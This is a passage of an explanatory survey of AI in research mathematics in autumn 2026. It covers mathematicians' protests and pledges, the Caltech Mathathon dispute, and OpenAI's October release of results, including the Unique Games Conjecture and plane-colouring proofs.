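The medallists' complaint about rushed announcements depends less on a philosophy of mathematics than their other complaints do. They write that companies leave no time to write up results properly, identify the new methods or cite relevant earlier work, and that this raises serious questions about attribution and plagiarism.

There was evidence from the previous two months. For example, Stephen Miller had complained about the August sphere-packing proof, and OpenAI had made its Navier–Stokes announcement only three days after the agents finished their work.

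More time might not solve the whole problem, because a model can reproduce an idea without any record of its source. Someone with the right expertise then has to recognise the source, so a delay helps only if a company uses it to consult such experts.

In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in the mathematics department at Berkeley, agrees with the medallists about the rushed announcements but points out that they rushed their own letter. An opinion of about a page does not need as much checking as a proof, and no one has accused the medallists of using other people's ideas without credit. Still, with a few more weeks and some outside readers, they might have answered several of the replies in advance, including the question of exactly what they wanted companies to do.

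### What students learn from problems

The medallists also value problems as training for students, whether or not the student succeeds, and Gowers tells a story that supports them. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that two nth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to a third when n is greater than 2. He started with cubes and wrote down the differences between neighbouring ones:

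| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of the differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| One step further | 6, 6 |

He then discovered that the same procedure works for any nth powers and always ends in a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 6 for cubes. It did not prove the theorem. But when his teachers reached the subject years later, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise. (He warns that he has partly reconstructed the story from a few memories half a century old.)

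Gans thinks students could still learn this way from solved problems if they just pretended not to know that a solution exists. He admits that people may lack the self-control to do this, and that a prize helps, but asks whether this matters if the other benefits are as great as mathematicians claim.

The story from Gowers's childhood gives Gans some support. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so the boy was working on a solved problem, and he learned a lot from it. But he did not know it was solved, and he hoped to go on to the general theorem, which nobody had proved. Pretending that a problem is unsolved is harder for a doctoral student with a model that could supply the answer in an afternoon. A student also has to produce something new to earn a doctorate, and needs practice in judging whether an unsolved problem is within reach. Solved problems don't teach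 that judgement very well, because they are already known to be within reach.

Pachter attacks a different part of the claim. The medallists call students and ideas the profession's "most precious resources", which it nurtures with great care, and he replies with cases from the history of fluid equations and neighbouring fields:

- Juliusz Schauder, whose work with Jean Leray became a basic tool, could not get a university post because of antisemitism. Mathematicians abroad turned down his appeals for help before the Germans murdered him.
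- Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in 1958 that the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations always have well-behaved solutions. She was shortlisted for the Fields Medal that year, but the committee passed her over.
- When Karen Uhlenbeck, later the first woman to win the Abel Prize, looked for a job around 1970, she heard that people did not hire women.

Pachter also notes that only one of the 25 signatories, Viazovska, is a woman. His examples show that the medallists' picture of the profession is too flattering, but not that losing good training problems would be harmless. A field that has often neglected its students might be especially bad at replacing those problems.

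### Who decides the outcome

The medallists end by saying that AI may benefit mathematics or destroy parts of it, and that the outcome will largely depend on "the humans in control of this new technology". Cowen (2026) objects in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* that they give "no actual argument" for this. He expects the outcome to depend mainly on how well mathematicians adapt. If explaining machine-proved theorems is as important as the medallists believe, mathematics departments can reward it with pay, promotion and status.

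Cowen finds it disturbing that future economists may no longer carry economic ways of thinking in their heads because they can get the right answer from an AI, and he admits that his own status depends on those skills. Still, he expects large benefits that current practitioners cannot foresee, and more money for mathematics in the medium term. He finds it odd that the complaint came so early and recommends some patience.

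Several mathematicians agree with him about what to focus on. Litt writes that the basic issue is the technology, whatever one thinks of the companies' behavior. Some colleagues seem to hope that companies will lose interest in mathematics or a financial bubble will burst, but existing models can already produce fairly good results for a few dollars each. By November, Calegari was arguing that mathematicians have far more control over hiring, publishing and training than over trillion-dollar companies.

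The medallists' strongest point is that some decisions belong to the companies. A mathematics department cannot decide whether OpenAI cites earlier work, warns specialists before a release, trains on unpublished drafts or discloses how many problems its models failed to solve. Universities also adapt slowly. Litt himself advises against redesigning the profession around whatever models cannot yet do, because the models improve faster than universities change. The medallists did say that the profession will have to adapt "in several ways", although they named none.

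The claim is too strong as they wrote it, though. Companies control how AI results reach mathematicians and who gets credit in the first announcement, but mathematicians decide whom to hire and what to teach. Those decisions will probably matter more for whether anyone still understands the subject in twenty years.

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposed that universities start by giving academic credit for what he calls a motivated explanation, one that answers "how would you think of that?" Unlike a proof, which usually begins with definitions and must be correct at every step, a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may also start from a wrong idea, if that is how a person would naturally reach the result.

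Sanderson accepts that Lean cannot check an explanation as it can a proof, so committees would have to use their judgement. He thinks they could at least ask whether the reader can tell where each new idea came from. As an example of how badly current rewards work, he cites Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a book of such explanations. Gowers has said that people with a Fields Medal feel freer to take on projects like that.

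Two months after the declaration, Tao went a good way towards meeting Doğan's and Cowen's objections. At Harvard in mid-November, he called for a "maths 2.0" in which mathematicians no longer judge one another by the number of problems they have solved and pay more attention to what they can do at a blackboard, according to Lausson's *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »* (2026).

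## Mathematicians who refuse to work with AI companies, September to November 2026

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) went public on 12 September, one day after the medallists' declaration. It asks its members to make promises about how they work, whereas the declaration doesn't require its signatories to do anything after signing.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) says in its founding announcement on the blog Proofs and Prompts that junior and senior mathematicians run it together, and that its main purpose is to defend mathematics and the people who work in it "from the jaws of AI companies". The blog received the text on the day the medallists published theirs, so the founders had probably been organising for some time.

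Some mathematicians had been arguing for refusal since the summer. After OpenAI announced its non-sofic group in August, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, told mathematicians not to work for AI companies. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* reports that Chu also called for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. It also mentions a preprint that argues for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics. In the blog post *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu writes that the statements in the Leiden Declaration are intelligent and unobjectionable but do not go far enough.

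The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) asks for less than a moratorium. It gives two kinds of reasons on its home page. The first is about mathematics. The AHM says people become experts "through writing and careful thinking" and will lose that expertise if machines do both for them. The second is about the AI industry, and would apply even if AI did mathematics no harm. The AHM considers the industry's effects on society, the environment and the economy grave, and its members "strive not to be complicit".

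### What members promise

Membership is free and public. The founding announcement says that anyone can join, but the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page limits it to people in mathematical research at graduate level or above. Everyone makes the first two of these commitments, and the third is optional:

1. Members do not work with commercial AI companies "by providing technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity".
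2. They do not publish mathematical texts that an AI model generated. This includes referee reports, lecture notes and teaching materials as well as papers and books.
3. Members of the "AI-free caucus" also find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting AI tools.

The first commitment is broader than the announcement's version, which was only "not to work for AI companies". It also covers working with them, for example as an unpaid adviser to OpenAI.

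*Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) gives an example of how much the first two commitments still allow. A mathematician who knows the rough outline of a proof asks a language model whether anyone has already published the result. The model finds a paper from the 1990s that nearly contains one of the steps she needs. It also speeds up a slow program and finds a counterexample to another step, which saves her weeks of trying to prove something false. She writes the paper herself, in about half the time it would otherwise have taken.

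She could be an ordinary member of the AHM, since she wrote every sentence herself and has no arrangement with a company, but she could not belong to the AI-free caucus because she used a model to explore examples.

| Activity | Ordinary member | AI-free caucus |
|---|---|---|
| Advising OpenAI, paid or unpaid | No | No |
| Appearing in a company's promotional video | No | No |
| Publishing lecture notes that a model wrote | No | No |
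| Asking a model for a proof, then writing it up in one's own words | Yes | No |
| Writing a proof in Lean by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Asking a model to plan a trip to a conference | Yes | Yes |

Other cases are harder to judge. A member who types an unpublished argument into a personal ChatGPT account has arguably provided mathematical knowledge, because OpenAI may train on it unless the member has opted out. The same worry arose over the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge put into Codex. A member who asks a model to polish the English of a paper may also have trouble telling their own writing from the model's output.

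Joint papers also complicate the pledge. If one author pastes in an introduction that a model wrote, a co-author who belongs to the AHM cannot publish the paper without breaking the second commitment. This is presumably why members also promise to tell their collaborators about the commitments. The commitments mention no penalty, so the pledge depends on members' honesty and on their colleagues being able to see their names.

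### A thousand members

The AHM had 808 members in early October, 532 of them in the AI-free caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008, including 654 in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). No later count has surfaced. Some of the 200 new members may have joined in response to OpenAI's October release, but the AHM updates its list only about once a week, so others may have joined before the release.

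The French headline, "Why 1,008 mathematicians refuse OpenAI's AI", is wrong about 354 of them, the members outside the caucus. They have promised not to work with OpenAI or publish what its models write, but they can still use those models for research.

The September declaration had about seven times as many signatures, and the Leiden Declaration has more than four times as many. Unsurprisingly, fewer people joined an organisation that asks more of them. But the first commitment requires little of mathematicians whom no AI company has approached, probably the majority. Giving up AI in research is a bigger sacrifice, because anyone can use a chatbot and colleagues who do may work faster. The 654 may therefore be a better measure of how many people will accept a real disadvantage.

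Abstainers also have a nickname, "AI vegans". Jennifer Chu (2026) used it in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, MIT's report on a panel discussion in November.

### The Caltech Mathathon

The sharpest argument over taking AI companies' money was about a student competition. In August, Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old undergraduate at Caltech, suggested to some friends that they lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the students asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount, and OpenAI then pledged the same.

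The students planned for 100 teams to spend 40 hours on open conjectures. The Caltech Mathathon (2026) website called the event the first hackathon for research-level mathematics and initially gave the dates as 9 to 11 October. It listed three recent AI successes and marked one as "unverified".

Chu drafted the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* to oppose the event, which by then had moved to 30 October. Proofs and Prompts published the letter on 10 September, two days before the AHM's announcement. Chu and the other signatories argue that AI companies treat research mathematics as an advertising opportunity. A mathematician who proves a theorem also gives talks about it, explains the method, trains students and tries not to overtake a colleague who has nearly finished the same proof. The signatories write that the companies take the prestige and leave this work to others, who also have to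 check the results without pay or credit.

The signatories expected the Mathathon to make this worse. Undergraduates might not be able to tell whether their results were correct, and the rules did not require them to write anything up. Researchers already working on the same problems might have to abandon their projects, and the companies would mainly care whether Claude or ChatGPT had proved the flashiest theorem. They asked the students to call the event off.

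The organisers responded on the same blog that day. Their original plan had already addressed part of the complaint by requiring teams to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the teams understood them. The first prizes would have gone to promising, well-explained work, with a second round after "the math community" had had time to verify the results. The plan was a reasonable way to discourage nonsense, but it relied on the outside labour that the signatories objected to.

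Specialists could have had many proofs to verify. On the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, a solution had cost about $10,000 on average, including failed attempts. At that rate, $2 million would pay for about 200 results, and more if the teams chose easier problems. This estimate is rough, but even a few dozen hurried proofs would have kept specialists busy.

Other parts of the letter are weaker. The signatories write that AI companies "are engaging in research misconduct" and link to the Scientific American article about OpenAI's August results. That article covers only one company, and only one critic in it uses the word "misconduct". Another critic in the article, Francesco Fournier-Facio, nevertheless signed the letter. The signatories also call the claim that AI can solve conjectures faster than people "empirically dubious", although OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes solution two days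 before the letter.

They also warn that taking part could damage the students' reputations. That may be true, but the damage would come from other mathematicians, who could choose not to think less of a 19-year-old for entering a weekend competition.

### New proofs of old theorems

Sergei Gukov, a professor at Caltech, and Terence Tao persuaded the two sides to talk. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested that the teams look for new proofs of known theorems. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, told Quanta, "We realized you didn't have to solve an open problem to push mathematics forward."

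Zhao began collecting existing proofs that are long and hard to understand. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means, roughly, that it is built entirely from the simplest kind of building block. The proof is more than 250 pages long and fills the whole autumn 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. It was an early step towards the classification of finite simple groups. A team led by Georges Gonthier finished checking it by computer in 2012, so the theorem is not in doubt, and a shorter proof would be valuable only if it helped people understand why the theorem is true.

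The change meets several of the objections in the letter. If a theorem was already proved in 1963, nobody loses the chance to prove it first, and a new proof makes a much less exciting headline for a company. The organisers also decided to give some teams two months after the 40 hours to revise and write up their work with mentors. Somebody still has to check the proofs, but mentors would share that work, and a mistake would not mislead anyone about whether the theorem is true.

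The sponsors also changed. OpenAI abruptly withdrew as the talks began, and Anthropic later left by agreement with the organisers. The Society for Artificial Intelligence Research (SAIR), a nonprofit that Tao leads, and XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, took over the funding and logistics. The two sides announced the new format in a joint statement on Tao's blog on 28 September.

Tao told Quanta that there had been less disagreement than the first reports suggested, because everyone involved wanted to "move mathematics forward". Zhao still saw a big divide, with 2,000 mathematicians signing the letter and 2,000 people applying to take part or act as judges. Quanta itself put the number of signatures at "several thousand", while Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod* has "hundreds". Even if both of Zhao's figures are right, they don't show that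 the profession is evenly split. The signatories had to be researchers, doctoral students or members of the Caltech community, and some applicants may only have wanted to use expensive software for free for a weekend.

The organisers postponed the event from 30 October to mid-November. No account of the results has surfaced. If the organisers kept to their schedule, the selected teams will be writing until about mid-January 2027.

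### The statement of 7 October

OpenAI published its October release on 6 October, and the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) responded the next day. In the *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the association's communications group urges mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". The request goes further than the pledge in addressing all mathematicians, but it names only one company. Tao reposted the statement on his blog, with a note that AI had converted the file to the right format.

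The group writes that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and that releasing more than 700 files at once demonstrates power, not scholarship. It does not identify an error in any of the files. It also rejects OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics. That rejection is hard to reconcile with James Maynard's praise for the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The AHM could reply that a subject advances only when people understand more, and that manuscripts alone do not achieve this. But by that standard it is too early to judge whether the release advances mathematics, since people had had one day to read the manuscripts.

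The statement's main charge is that OpenAI ignored the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week earlier, begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The AHM quotes this request fairly, but its description of the request as the "central premise" of AGMAI's position is doubtful. AGMAI wrote its recommendations for the case where companies continue the testing, and most of the document is about how they should release the results.

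At least some of OpenAI's testing was over before the advisers asked on 29 September for testing to stop. AGMAI had already surveyed mathematicians about a case in which OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details. Two manuscripts in the October release, on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, have 23 and 24 September in their file names. Publishing them on 6 October did not in itself go against the request, but continuing to test new problems after 29 September would have.

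Actu Alt Plus reports that OpenAI is funding a programme at the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics that also supports Quanta Magazine, and suggests watching how many researchers join despite the boycott. That number would be a better test of the AHM's influence than its membership, because those who join will have had an actual offer they could turn down.

### Refusing or taking part

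Someone who believes that the AI industry does grave harm has a reason not to help it, even if refusing changes nothing. How convincing this reason is depends on one's view of the industry and has little to do with the quality of the industry's theorems. But the AHM also wants to protect mathematics, and for that it matters whether refusing changes anything.

Mathematicians who refuse technical work probably won't slow the companies down much, since OpenAI apparently managed without a specialist in fluid dynamics when its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Refusing to vouch for the companies' results may have more effect. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the unit-distance disproof in May, which gave it a credibility that OpenAI could not have supplied itself. OpenAI's post about ten Erdős problems the previous October badly lacked that credibility. The AHM's ban on consultation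 and publicity may therefore hurt a company more than its ban on technical work.

Refusing also has a drawback for mathematics. A member of the AHM could not have helped OpenAI find the missing citations in its August manuscript before the company released it. If everyone who cares about attribution refuses to advise the companies, they will consult people who care less about it or consult nobody.

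Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration, chose to join AGMAI. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) explains that the group grew out of OpenAI's response to the declaration, but that its nine members are independent of the company. They receive no pay, nobody else joins their discussions, and apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. They aim to represent mathematicians' interests, though Hairer admits that they "may end up doing a terrible job at it".

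Mathematicians who talk to AI companies are not necessarily optimistic about them. In early August, leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices to discuss what would be left for people to do. In a Philadelphia Inquirer story about the meeting (2026), Daniel Litt said there was a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost".

Taking part also has drawbacks. The AHM complains that OpenAI claims legitimacy from AGMAI, and a company can do this even if the advisers have criticised it. Close contact can also limit what people can say later. Ben Green (2026) presented the fellows' warning on Tao's blog in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. Tao added a note that he supported it but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry.

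Refusal is open to a different objection when it becomes a rule for other people. Sinclair (2026), in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, defends the freedom to play with a question for ten minutes, try a ridiculous example or ask a machine what happens. He writes that people need neither a company's endorsement nor the permission of "a mandarin class of caretakers" to do this. The AHM's pledge is compatible with that freedom because nobody has to join. But the AHM's working groups also plan to propose policies for teaching, hiring and journals, which could bind people who never made the pledge. A journal has good reasons to reject papers that their authors don't understand, but it would need a much better reason to reject a paper because its author had asked a model for a counterexample.

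Mathematicians can also try to shape AI tools without working for the companies that sell them. On 7 October Caltech (2026) announced an AI platform, built with the American Institute of Mathematics, to organise and support mathematical work while keeping its more human aspects in view. The AHM's first commitment mentions only commercial companies, so it does not rule out projects like this. Members of the AI-free caucus, however, could not use such a platform to look for proofs.

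The Mathathon is the best evidence so far of what public opposition and talking can each achieve, and changing the event took both. According to the letter, the students had turned down earlier suggestions for restructuring it and reconsidered only after a large number of mathematicians publicly opposed it. The signatories had demanded that the students cancel the event, but once the two sides were talking, one signatory proposed the better idea of finding new proofs of old theorems.

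## OpenAI's release of 372 groups of results, October 2026

Eight days after the Caltech Mathathon switched from open problems to old theorems, OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems at once.

### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI used an unreleased internal model. The company had used about 10,000 agents under human direction for the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier. In October, according to Dent, most of the results each came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of ChatGPT that spends longest on an answer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens, thousands of times as many.

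People still chose the problems and wrote the prompts. But if one agent worked alone from one prompt, nobody was passing it ideas from other agents, so the model deserves more of the credit than it did for Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI acknowledges that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours. Nobody had asked for the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 families, reports that the model was given a prompt about a related question and took up the conjecture as a step towards answering that question.

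### Why 722 manuscripts make 372 families

OpenAI listed each family of results under one heading. Family 102, for example, is "The Unique Games Conjecture and optimal approximation thresholds". It contains a proof of the conjecture and separate manuscripts on the well-known network problems Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and Min-UnCut. Researchers had long known that the conjecture implies the results on Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, but the model also proved them directly.

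Families differ in size. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the parts of the release closest to computer science, lists 73 manuscripts in 40 families for theoretical computer science and 50 manuscripts in 37 families for combinatorics. Some manuscripts also supersede others. Of the three on matrix multiplication, the last has the best bound.

The boundaries between families are partly a matter of taste. For example, two results closely related to the Unique Games Conjecture, one on a similar kind of game and one on colouring networks, each have their own family (105 and 106). Somebody else could have sorted the same manuscripts into 350 families or 450. The number 372 therefore reasonably describes how OpenAI organised its release, but it isn't a natural count of problems.

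### About 9 per cent of 4,000

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues. If we divide the number of families by the number of problems, we get

372 / 4,000 = 0.093

or about 9 per cent. This looks like a success rate, but it isn't a clean one, mainly because many of the 372 are not full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63 per cent as fully solved, which is about 234 families, and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Counting only the full solutions gives about 6 per cent.

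The division also mixes two units, families of results and problems. A family may settle several problems, and the model could prove something nobody had asked it to prove, as with the Unique Games Conjecture. The quasi-Riemann proof, which used extra computing, counts the same as a result that took three hours. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts soon after the release.

A success rate depends on the list of problems. A model would do better on 4,000 obscure questions than on 4,000 famous ones. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI gave a rate of 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. The same model could score 45 per cent on one list and 9 per cent on another. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of the problems on Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, but it had to write each proof in Lean, so that figure is not comparable either.

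OpenAI had not published the number of problems attempted for its ten August results. Even a rough count is useful because it lets us estimate the cost per result, including failures. For the October release, the model attempted nearly 11 problems for each family of results it produced. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, which is a guess, each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. The top of that range is close to the cost of a solution on the Erdős benchmark, which was about $10,000.

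### What came with the manuscripts

By 10 October about two in five of the results had Lean proofs. OpenAI also published estimates of the computing used, the number of problems attempted, and rules for revising the manuscripts and adding citations. It promised to pay for workshops and conferences on major results by AI, and to work towards releasing the model responsibly.

OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results. For the same ten, it released summaries of the model's reasoning labelled "reasoning traces", a name that Leech and colleagues consider wrong for something so compressed. For the rest, outsiders cannot see whether the prompt only stated the problem or also contained a hint, and they cannot follow the model's false starts.

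OpenAI also did not name any authors. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who responded in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), took this to imply that mathematics is no longer a human activity. But OpenAI's stated reason, given in August, was that human names on a model's arguments would be misleading. Wilton also complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. The complaint about failures is not quite fair, given the figure of about 4,000, but how the problems were selected is important for judging that figure.

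### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, while working on a doctorate. A unique game is a puzzle with variables, a fixed list of labels, and constraints that each connect two variables. The solver gives every variable a label and tries to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The game is called "unique" because, once one variable in a constraint has a label, exactly one label for the other variable satisfies the constraint.

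Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and that counting wraps around, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Here is a game with three variables:

- b = a + 1
- c = b + 1
- a = c + 1

If a is 0, then b must be 1 and c must be 2, and the last constraint also holds because 2 + 1 = 0. But if we change the last constraint to a = c + 2, going once round the circle adds 4, which is the same as adding 1, so a would have to equal a + 1. No labelling can then satisfy more than two of the three constraints.

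We can easily check whether all the constraints of a game can be satisfied at once. We pick a label for one variable, use the constraints to work out the other labels, and start again with a different label if we reach a contradiction. This method fails when even 1 per cent of the constraints are wrong, because we don't know which ones they are, and one wrong constraint gives us wrong labels for everything that follows.

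Suppose the best labelling of a large game is known to satisfy either at least 99 per cent of the constraints or at most 1 per cent. Khot conjectured that deciding which is the case is NP-hard if there are enough labels, however close the two percentages are to 100 and 0. NP-hard means that an efficient method would also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

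They were much less sure about the conjecture. Dor Minzer, then a graduate student, told Quanta Magazine (2018) that some people thought somebody would eventually refute it. That year Khot, Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker statement, building on work with Irit Dinur and Guy Kindler. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) explains that, for unique games, the proof makes it NP-hard to tell whether just under half the constraints can be satisfied or almost none. Boaz Barak, previously a prominent doubter, called this very strong evidence that the full conjecture was true. Proving the full conjecture still required replacing "just under half" with "nearly all" in that result.

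OpenAI's model did that by giving, for any fixed percentages of this kind, an efficient procedure that turns 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into a unique game. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of requirements can all be met, where each requirement offers three ways to meet it. If they can all be met, nearly all the constraints of the game can hold together, and otherwise hardly any can. An efficient way of telling these two kinds of game apart would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently. Each constraint fixes the difference between two labels, as in the example with a, b and c.

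Xie's explanation of the main idea is provisional, because an AI system did the first reading of each family for the survey. Proofs of this kind construct a game that an honest player, who knows how to meet all the requirements, can nearly always win, and that a bluffer nearly always loses. In the 2018 version, even honest players lost about half the time. The new proof hides each label inside a much larger space and recovers it by a nonlinear rule. The game then tests players with random changes to the hidden data. These changes disrupt every complicated strategy based on linear formulas but rarely affect the label, so honest players still nearly always pass. Bluffers are left with only fairly simple strategies, which a 2018 theorem already rules out. Barak and two colleagues had tried to reach the same goal with more complicated tests, but could not fit them into a complete proof.

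The procedure turns a 3SAT problem into a much larger unique game. The game's size is an enormous but fixed power of the problem's size, which is enough for the procedure to count as efficient here. This growth explains how unique games can have a known algorithm that runs in subexponential time, which is faster than brute force, even though nobody expects 3SAT to have one. That difference had seemed a reason to doubt any proof.

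A Lean version of the proof, in 475 files, covers the full statement and also proves several famous older theorems from scratch. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the conjecture for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impression of the manuscript: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." She found much of it unclear, with many references to earlier work that it didn't properly discuss.

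Minzer, by then a professor at MIT, had spent seven years on related questions. On 11 September, friends began to pass on rumours that OpenAI had a proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). Minzer and two graduate students, Fei and Wang, had recently proved a result about 4-to-1 games, in which up to four labels for one variable can go with the same label for the other, but they had not finished writing it up. Three days after hearing the rumours, they posted 95 pages with a first-page note that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

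Their paper, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), implies that even when a network can be coloured with three colours so that connected points differ, it is NP-hard to find such a colouring with a hundred colours, or any other fixed number. OpenAI's release contained stronger results on games. If the three researchers had waited to polish the text, few people outside the field would have heard of their proof.

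### What the conjecture means for Max-Cut

Computer scientists cared about the conjecture because it implied many other results. The best-known example concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so people look for one that is nearly as good. Assigning each point to a group by coin toss puts half the connections between the groups on average.

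In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. Their algorithm represents each point by an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and turns the arrows so that connected ones point as far apart as possible. Each connection adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to a total, where θ is the angle between its two arrows, and this total is at least as large as the best possible cut. The algorithm then slices the space with a random plane through the origin, and the arrows on each side form a group. The plane separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/π.

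At the worst angle, about 134 degrees, a connection counts 0.847 towards the total, but the slice cuts it only 74.4 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 0.878. So if the best division cuts 1,000 connections, the algorithm cuts at least 878 on average. Thirty years of work had not improved this guarantee. We now know that improving it for every network is NP-hard, even to 880 out of 1,000.

The model proved a similar result for Vertex Cover, where the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every connection has at least one chosen end. A simple method is to find a connection with neither end chosen, choose both ends, and repeat. This never takes more than twice the smallest number of points, because any solution needs at least one end of each of those connections. The model proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

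Dozens of other theorems began with "if the Unique Games Conjecture is true". *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), a paper from the same month, still derives a hardness result from the conjecture. Such results are no longer conditional on it.

### Colouring the plane

In 1950 Edward Nelson asked how many colours are needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Until October 2026, mathematicians knew only that the answer was five, six or seven.

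A simple argument shows that three colours are not enough. Suppose two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 share a side. With three colours, the two tips opposite that side must have the same colour, because each tip differs from both ends of the side. The tips are √3 apart, so any two points √3 apart would have to match. But two points can each be √3 from a third point and 1 from each other. Both would match the third point, so they would also match each other, which the rules forbid. The seven points used in this argument form the Moser spindle.

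Seven colours are enough, because we can tile the plane with regular hexagons slightly less than one unit across and colour them in a repeating pattern that keeps hexagons of the same colour far enough apart.

The lower limit stayed at four until 2018, when Aubrey de Grey found a finite set of points that needs five colours. An online collaboration called Polymath16 then looked for smaller examples and for sets that need more than five, as *Coloring Monomial Cayley Graphs* (2026) recounts, but never found a set that needs six. In November 2026 Heule and Przybocki reduced the smallest known set that needs five colours from 509 points to 449 (*From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph*, 2026).

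OpenAI's model proved that five colours are not enough for the plane, so the answer is six or seven. A theorem from the 1950s implies that some finite set of points in the plane also needs more than five colours. The model did not find such a set, Heule and Przybocki know of none, and the new proof does not indicate how large one would be.

The proof starts from a difficulty that does not arise with finite sets. A colour need not fill neat regions like the hexagons, and can be so scattered across the plane that it has no meaningful area. A colouring is called measurable if every colour in it has a meaningful area. Measurable colourings are easier to rule out because we can calculate how much of one colour lies at distance 1 from another. For decades, specialists had thought the measurable problem and the original one might have different answers.

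According to Xie, the central step is a theorem that connects the original problem to its measurable version. The model's proof takes any colouring, however wild, and averages it over many shifts and rotations. It then shows that the wild part behaves like noise and can be discarded. What remains is measurable and has almost no pairs of same-coloured points at distance 1. So if five colours were enough for the original problem, they would also be enough for the measurable version.

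The rest of the proof rules out the measurable version. It examines which colours can appear in each direction around a point and shows that almost every direction has at most two. It then combines this with an argument about continuous shapes and ends with a single Moser spindle. Xie's survey found no earlier theorem like the one connecting the two kinds of colouring, and *Euclidean Ramsey Theory for Lines and Finite Configurations* (2026) describes the techniques as "entirely new".

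The Lean version has about 24,500 lines, but its main statement is very short: no function from the complex numbers to a set of five colours is a proper colouring. The complex numbers are a standard way of describing the points of a plane. Someone who knows a little Lean can check that the statement matches the intended problem far more easily than they could for the Unique Games Conjecture.

Other mathematicians have already used the idea. *Measurable obstructions for unmeasurable colourings* (2026) shows that the ordinary and measurable problems have the same answer in spaces of four or more dimensions. *Ordinary and measurable colorings of Euclidean three-space* (2026) deals with three dimensions. The mathematicians who wrote it had been working on related questions since August. They disclose that, the day after OpenAI's release, they used ChatGPT to extract the main ideas from the proof,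 which another AI system had produced.

### Multiplying matrices

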